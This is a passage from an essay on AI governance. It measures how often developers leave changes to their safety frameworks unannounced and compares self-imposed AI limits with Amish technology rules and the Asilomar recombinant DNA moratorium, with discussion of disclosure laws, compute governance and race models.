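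### How much of the change goes unannounced

Google's removal of its list made headlines, but most changes to developers' limits are much smaller. A reader who does not compare two versions line by line depends on the company's own summary. In *Silent Revision* (September 2026), Zhu measured how reliable these summaries are. Zhu collected every public version that could still be found of twelve developers' frameworks, along with whatever each company had published about its revisions. Only seven developers had revised a framework. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

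Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose or what would follow. Turning "must" into "may" would count. A material change was announced if someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. It was partially announced if the account named the commitment or its general subject but left out what had happened to it. All other material changes were silent.

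The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. The strict rate counts both silent and partially announced changes as unidentified, while the lenient rate counts only silent ones. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy made 86 material changes, of which 28 were announced, 31 partially announced and 27 silent. Its strict rate is therefore 67 per cent (58/86) and its lenient rate 31 per cent (27/86).

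| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
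| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

In the eight revisions that came with an account of what had changed, companies left 64 per cent of material changes unannounced on the strict standard and 30 per cent on the lenient one. Of all the changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. On the strict standard, companies failed to identify 70 per cent of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened them.

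Google DeepMind's threshold for AI-accelerated research had mentioned a doubling of the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version referred only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. In its 2025 framework, it made this access discretionary but did not include the change among the twelve it listed. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and did not identify that change either.

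Weakenings go unmentioned more often than improvements, but companies need not have hidden them on purpose. People writing a summary can leave out details that nobody was thinking about, though this would affect improvements and weakenings alike, so it doesn't explain the difference. Zhu thinks the pattern fits organisations that describe what they have added more readily than what they have loosened, and draws no conclusion about motives.

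The figure of 75 per cent leaves out the 173 new commitments that the twelve revisions added. If these are included, weakenings make up about 48 per cent of all material changes. A new commitment may be trivial or may replace a better one, so neither figure measures how much protection the frameworks lost. Zhu also counted changes that went in both directions as weakenings. Without them, the 75 per cent figure falls to 70 per cent.

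The rates of silence exclude five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a marked-up copy showing every edit, though not which edits matter. The comparison between weakenings and strengthenings holds in seven of the eight revisions, but several of these contained only two to four strengthenings. Nobody has calculated the same rate for other kinds of corporate policy, so it is unclear whether 64 per cent is unusual.

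The greatest weakness is the coding. A Claude model made the first pass through all 710 commitments, and Zhu then checked many of them against the texts. Other runs and other Claude models repeated the work, but no human did so independently. On a sample of fifty commitments, coding by two of these models gave strict rates of 52 and 55 per cent, compared with 58 from Zhu's. Their coding often differed from Zhu's on whether a change was announced or only partially announced, and agreement on this question fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its policy accounts for 165 of the 392 changes used to calculate the rates of silence. Nothing suggests that the coding was biased towards Anthropic, since version 3.0 of its policy shows more weakenings than any other revision, but a human coder ought to check.

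A count of changes also gives each one equal weight, although a few matter far more than the rest. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in a personal post that its biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause. In its official announcement, Anthropic explains at some length why it loosened its unilateral commitments but does not use the word "pause".

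## How far these cases apply to restraint in AI

An AI developer that rewords its safety framework resembles an Amish church that lets members move the telephone from the lane to the shop, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that the same pressures are at work. Among AI developers, there is much more evidence for some of the six mechanisms than for others.

Reinterpretation has left the most evidence in AI. Companies have kept their frameworks while narrowing what the commitments cover, and in their own accounts of these revisions they left out nearly two thirds of the material changes. Anthropic raised its threshold for AI-accelerated research two weeks after saying that it was becoming hard to rule out a crossing of the old one.

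Trade pressure is well documented as a stated motive of AI companies. It appears in Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses about careless competitors and in Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause. However, an Ontario farmer could see from the price per hundredweight how much using milk cans cost him, while Anthropic acted on a disadvantage it only expected.

Unequal gains among AI developers only resemble those in the guilds. A guild master who broke the cap on output profited because his colleagues kept it. AI developers have never agreed on a common cap, so none of them has been able to profit in this way.

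Workarounds are less likely when companies write their own rules. An Amish mechanic cannot change the Ordnung, so he rebuilds the machine, but a company can usually change its framework more easily than it can redesign a model. Workarounds would become more likely if someone else enforced the limit. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers a ban on training runs above a set amount of computing power. Developers could spread one run over many small clusters that each obey the limit, or get more out of a permitted model by letting it run for longer. These are forecasts about a hypothetical rule.

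Hidden use would be easy, because outsiders cannot see a training run the way neighbours can see equipment in a yard. Unannounced revisions to a published policy are only loosely similar, since anyone can compare the two versions. Anthropic's minor lapses are known because the company reported them. Outsiders could not distinguish a company that had concealed a serious breach from one that had committed none.

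Turnover could plausibly weaken AI commitments, but the best-known reversals happened under the leaders who had made them. Dario Amodei ran Anthropic both when it adopted its pause commitment and when it dropped it, and Sundar Pichai was Google's chief executive both when it made its commitment in 2018 and when it reversed it in 2025. They are closer to the kibbutz founders who wanted kettles than to the founders' grandchildren. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which asks how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, covers both possibilities. It points out that a promise loses credibility because new people may take over the decision, and because those who stay may change their minds as their power grows. New staff may still matter at lower levels. A researcher could test this by asking employees who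 joined before and after a commitment how much they would give up to keep it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The Amish limit what their members use, whereas a safety framework limits what a company builds or releases. If a church in Holmes County accepts smartphones, any harm falls mainly on that church, and a church in Lancaster can still refuse them. If one developer releases a model that helps people make biological weapons, its competitors can't protect anyone from that model by being cautious with their own.

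The Amish also depend on a society that does not share their limits. Outsiders design the vans they hire and write the Linux software inside Hoover's word processors. A church can therefore watch its neighbours live with a machine for twenty years before deciding whether to allow it. A developer working on the most capable AI models has nobody ahead of it to watch, so it can learn some of what it needs to know about a danger only by building the model.

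Leaving an AI company is easier than leaving a community that shuns former members. A researcher who objects to a decision can work for a competitor without being cut off from his family. The strict families who left Mexico over rubber tyres took their limits to Bolivia and farmed there, whereas Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI partly over differences about safety, built a company that competes with it.

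The last difference is how quickly the limits change. Amish communities took about a century to move the telephone from the end of the lane into the workshop, while Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

Writers who recommend the Amish example for AI are mostly thinking of users, to whom several of these differences do not apply. Ethan Zuckerman, a scholar of the internet, wrote *The Amish approach to AI* (Prospect, 2024) after giving Google's NotebookLM a long article from his own laboratory. The program summarised it well, with footnotes, and did not answer a question about snakes because his documents were about social media. He was impressed, but worried that students who relied on it would never learn to synthesise research themselves. He urges academics to evaluate such tools before adopting them, as he believes the Amish do.

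This is reasonable advice for a university department, which can restrict its own students' use of a program whatever other departments do. But it makes Amish practice sound more orderly than it is, since some members may already depend on a device by the time the church rules on it. A department also has no baptismal vow to hold its members to the decision. Zuckerman asks whether scholars have any hope of slowing these systems down, and the Amish case offers no grounds for that hope, because their refusal to own cars never slowed car production.

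The historian Dixie Dillon Lane writes in Front Porch Republic's *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country*, a response to Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on technology, that new AI products arrive faster than a family or a school can judge them one by one. She would therefore decide on the whole category first and then allow exceptions. She notes that the Amish refused to own and drive cars, and could then work out when to ride in one.

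The car rule supports Lane, since it was simple and has lasted a century. But a car is easy to recognise, while AI is increasingly added to things people have already accepted. Lewis Wengerd's church had ruled on flip phones before anyone could call a chatbot from one. Lane's rule would also have to come from a body that can bind its members, such as a school board. For developers, the nearest equivalent was Google's list of applications it would not pursue, which was categorical and lasted less than seven years.

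### A closer case: recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists in a competitive field once limited their own experiments before anyone knew how dangerous the work was. By 1973 they could join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer.

In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join the genes of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique for joining DNA, also signed. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history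 of science and says that everyone observed it. Since the pause was voluntary, that probably means only that no breach came to light.

The pause lasted just over seven months and ended in February 1975 at a conference centre on the Californian coast, as Fredrickson (1991) describes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. About 150 scientists attended, some 90 of them American and the rest from twelve other countries. Berg had chosen the final list. A group called Science for the People sent an open letter asking for public participation and a longer moratorium, but the conference did not formally discuss it. On the last morning, the participants voted overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Four or five opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had helped to launch the moratorium and now wanted to end it without such detailed restrictions.

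The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full guidelines, issued in July 1976, set four levels of physical containment, the highest with airlocks and showers on the way out. For some experiments they also required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. The NIH first relaxed the rules substantially at the end of 1978, loosened them quickly in the early 1980s, and by about 1982 had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions.

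### Erosion or learning

Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, gives evidence that restraint eroded. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer. The application did not violate the moratorium, which covered experiments, but it gave two signatories' universities a stake in work that the signatories had asked others to delay. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and several groups raced to clone the insulin gene.

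In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat insulin genes in a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones, which they eventually destroyed. A writer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory found that it was "almost chic not to know the NIH rules" there.

The guidelines were strict about natural human DNA because it might carry unknown viruses, so Genentech worked around them by having chemists build the insulin gene from scratch. The company obeyed the rule and beat its competitors. Its method also served the rule's purpose, since a gene built by chemists cannot bring an unknown virus with it. The black-box phone never addressed the ministers' worries as completely.

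*Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright, 2016) argues that governments, companies and scientists settled the controversy by pressing their interests rather than by resolving the technical questions.

The evidence for learning is also good. Experts who met at Falmouth in 1977 concluded that the usual laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous one. Biologists discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the genes of higher organisms. Bacteria apparently cannot process them, so most natural animal genes would not work in bacteria. Both findings came before the NIH relaxed its rules. In a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH's advisory committee, estimates that the restrictions delayed research by two or three years at most.

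The timing doesn't show whether regulators freed experiments because they were learning or because they were under pressure, since the commercial race sped up in the same years. The order in which they freed experiments is also hard to interpret. Regulators who were learning might start with the experiments that had the best new evidence, and regulators under pressure with the ones companies wanted, but these overlapped. The discovery of introns concerned the genes of higher organisms, which companies also wanted to clone.

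The purpose of the limit is a better guide, because Berg's committee wrote it down in advance. The committee asked scientists to wait until they had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. By 1979 they had done much of both, so most of the relaxation was adaptation. Commercial interest probably sped up the relaxation, and at San Francisco it led people to ignore a rule that was still in force. Fredrickson directed the NIH at the time and Walters sat on its committee, so both had reason to think the system worked.

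*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Asilomar as proof that research can be carefully controlled without sacrificing progress, and points to decades of research without a documented public health incident. That record would look the same if the experiments had never been dangerous, so it cannot show that the controls prevented anything.

The most important difference for AI is the source of funding. A laboratory that defied the guidelines could lose its NIH grants. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without authorisation. The NIH penalised his existing grants and made it harder for him to win new ones for three years. Private companies were outside this system and submitted their plans voluntarily. The leading AI developers are also private companies. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous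 Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that control of computing power could give regulators leverage they otherwise lack, because advanced AI needs so much of it.

### Remedies for quiet changes and hidden breaches

A duty to list every change to a safety framework would directly address silent reinterpretation. OpenAI would have had to announce that outside researchers' access to its models had become discretionary. The duty would not have prevented the change, but critics could have objected at the time.

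Rules in California and the European Union go part of the way toward making AI developers account for changes to their own commitments. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and, if they materially change it, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to keep a changelog saying how and why each version differs. Neither clearly requires an entry for every altered commitment, and a general explanation is a poor substitute. Anthropic published a long explanation of this general kind for its February 2026 rewrite of its commitments, after the California law had taken effect.

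The California law also allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a developer fails to follow its own framework. This makes promises enforceable but gives cautious developers a reason to promise less. A company could write a modest framework for the regulator and keep its more ambitious commitments in a separate document. The EU code goes further in that companies should proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, though they set the criteria themselves.

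Outside assessors can find hidden breaches and check how a company applies its own definitions. Because METR had Anthropic's unredacted risk report, it could work out how close the company was to its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which readers of the public version could not have known.

An assessor who works inside a company could see more, including models that only the staff use. Unlike a guild inspector, he would not be a competitor interested in trade secrets. But he sees only what the company lets him see, and he cannot expel the company from anything or stop a training run. His findings would matter most where a law or an agreement already specified what should follow from them.

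### Agreements that bind rivals

Disclosure and inspection leave the pressure to keep up with competitors in place. Only an agreement that covers those competitors can remove it, and for AI that agreement would have to include rival states.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to challenge the common assumption that no state would keep such an agreement. In its model, two states choose between racing towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, and pausing for maximum safety. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. A catastrophe ruins both states, whichever caused it.

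In a simplified version, a safe win is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −C, and losing is worth nothing. If two equal states both pause, each has an even chance of winning, so pausing is worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses is sure to win, but its victory has a 15 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing is therefore the worse choice when C is above 2.3. A state that is far behind gets nothing if both pause, so it will race against a paused leader as long as C is below 5.7, however small its chance of overtaking.

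| | C above which pausing pays, if the loser gets nothing | C above which pausing pays, if the loser still gets 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal states | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| A follower whose rival has paused | 5.7 | 3.7 |

Restraint is therefore easier when losing is bearable, and the state that is behind is the hardest to persuade. In the ribbon trade, by contrast, the richest masters broke ranks. The figures also assume that the other state pauses. In this version of the model, a state that expects an equally matched rival to race does better by racing too, however bad a catastrophe would be, so even two states that fear catastrophe need some way to trust each other. The published model adds uncertainty about who would win, which may lead a state to pause alone if it is frightened enough.

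The model's results depend on how bad each government believes a catastrophe would be. As evidence that fear is growing, Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe, but voters' fears are only a rough guide to what a government would accept. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for that kind of prohibition on superintelligence.

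Trust would depend on inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, the same year as the Asilomar conference, is a warning. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that individual scientists organised Asilomar, while the convention was a treaty between states. The treaty had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while belonging to it.

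Barnett proposes a system that would be easier to check. States would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and forbid training above a threshold. This is possible for now because a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips and fairly few data centres hold most of them.

The threshold would wear down even if everybody obeyed it. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, and estimates of the yearly improvement range from threefold to sixtyfold. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, at the slower rate it would take about 370 after three years. At the faster rate it would take three chips after two years, too few for any inspector to find. Barnett would therefore restrict some research as well, though research is much harder to verify than a building full of chips.

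A mistake would also be hard to undo. The church at Belle Center could make its members sell their lawn tractors, but nobody can prove to a rival that every copy of a model has been deleted, because a copy fits on an ordinary disk. Barnett works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates a halt to frontier development, but this argument doesn't depend on supporting a halt.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) offers a similar design for a global "pause button" and concludes that only the collective will to build it is missing. Collective will was usually the difficult part for communities that gave up their limits.

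### A limit that moves

A promise to hold back may fail simply because the person who made it no longer wants to keep it. Economists call a policy time-consistent if its maker would still choose to follow it at every later stage. Anthropic's original pause commitment turned out not to be time-consistent, since the company withdrew it when it began to expect that keeping it would hurt the company.

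In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) looked for a policy without this weakness. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that may prove good or harmful. People learn about the danger both from scaling up and from the passage of time. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because it escapes some of the harm or collects more than its share of the gains. In each period, the regulator caps the scale of the technology at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and it adjusts the cap as evidence arrives.

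Suppose that society gains 10 a year from scaling up if the technology is good and loses 60 a year if it is harmful. The firm receives the whole gain but bears only 20 of the loss. With a 20 per cent chance of harm, the firm expects to gain 4 and would go ahead, but society expects to lose 4, so the regulator keeps the cap. If a year's evidence lowers the chance to 10 per cent, society expects to gain 3 and the regulator raises the cap. If the chance rises to 30 per cent, the firm still expects to gain 1, but the regulator keeps the cap. Each decision follows the regulator's current estimate of what is best for society, so it never has to honour an old promise that it now regrets.

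Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a cap gives the best guaranteed result for society, whatever the firm privately knows and however strongly it prefers risk. This is because a firm more willing to take risks than the public will go slower than the cap only when it has learned something that would make the public want to slow down too. They also prove that, for a technology with a finite number of levels, no other policy with this guarantee is time-consistent. Under any other such policy, the regulator would at some stage do better by changing the rules, and a firm that foresaw this could adjust its behaviour to influence the new rules.

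The proofs assume away many of the pressures that have worn limits down elsewhere. There is only one firm, so no rival can overtake it while it waits. The regulator acts in society's interest, sees how far the technology has advanced, and can impose an infinite penalty for exceeding the cap. Nobody can reverse the technology, which is truer of a released model than of a bulk milk tank. The cap also comes from a regulator, not from the firm itself. A company that set its own cap would use its own estimate of the harm, and in the example it would go ahead at once. The result is therefore most useful for designing a limit that an outside body already has the power to enforce. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should decide the cap and how anyone would monitor it.

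### The case for limits that can change

A mistaken limit does more harm the longer it lasts. Steel wheels had become a mistake in the hills of Blue Creek, whatever their merits in Shipyard. Fredrickson came to think that the Asilomar rules had restricted experiments so severely that they delayed the discovery of how dangerous the experiments really were. By early 1979 even Maxine Singer, one of the first to call for caution, complained that the rules were not loosening fast enough.

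Limits on AI could do similar damage. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments premature, because the more powerful systems that followed had caused no significant harm and had taught researchers a great deal. But three years without significant harm will not convince anyone who expects the serious danger to come suddenly. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* acknowledges that restricting access to AI also concentrates power among those who still have it and may delay defences against misuse.

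An overly strict rule is easier to correct than an overly loose one in at least one respect. Regulators can still relax a strict rule late, as the NIH did after losing two or three years, but nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model. This favours starting strict and loosening with evidence, as the long moratorium in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would do by permitting more activities as understanding improved. However, delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a medicine arrives three years late and people it would have saved have already died.

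A limit that is meant to loosen needs a process for loosening that members can distinguish from giving up. The 1976 guidelines provided for amendment, according to the National Library of Medicine, but Walters thinks their main fault was the lack of a clear process for timely revision, which made every proposed change look like a violation of a fixed code. Berg's committee had said in general terms what scientists should wait for, but the guidelines did not specify in advance which findings would allow which experiments. An AI framework could specify which findings would loosen which limits when the developer adopts it, and could let someone who does not profit from the answer judge whether those findings have been made.
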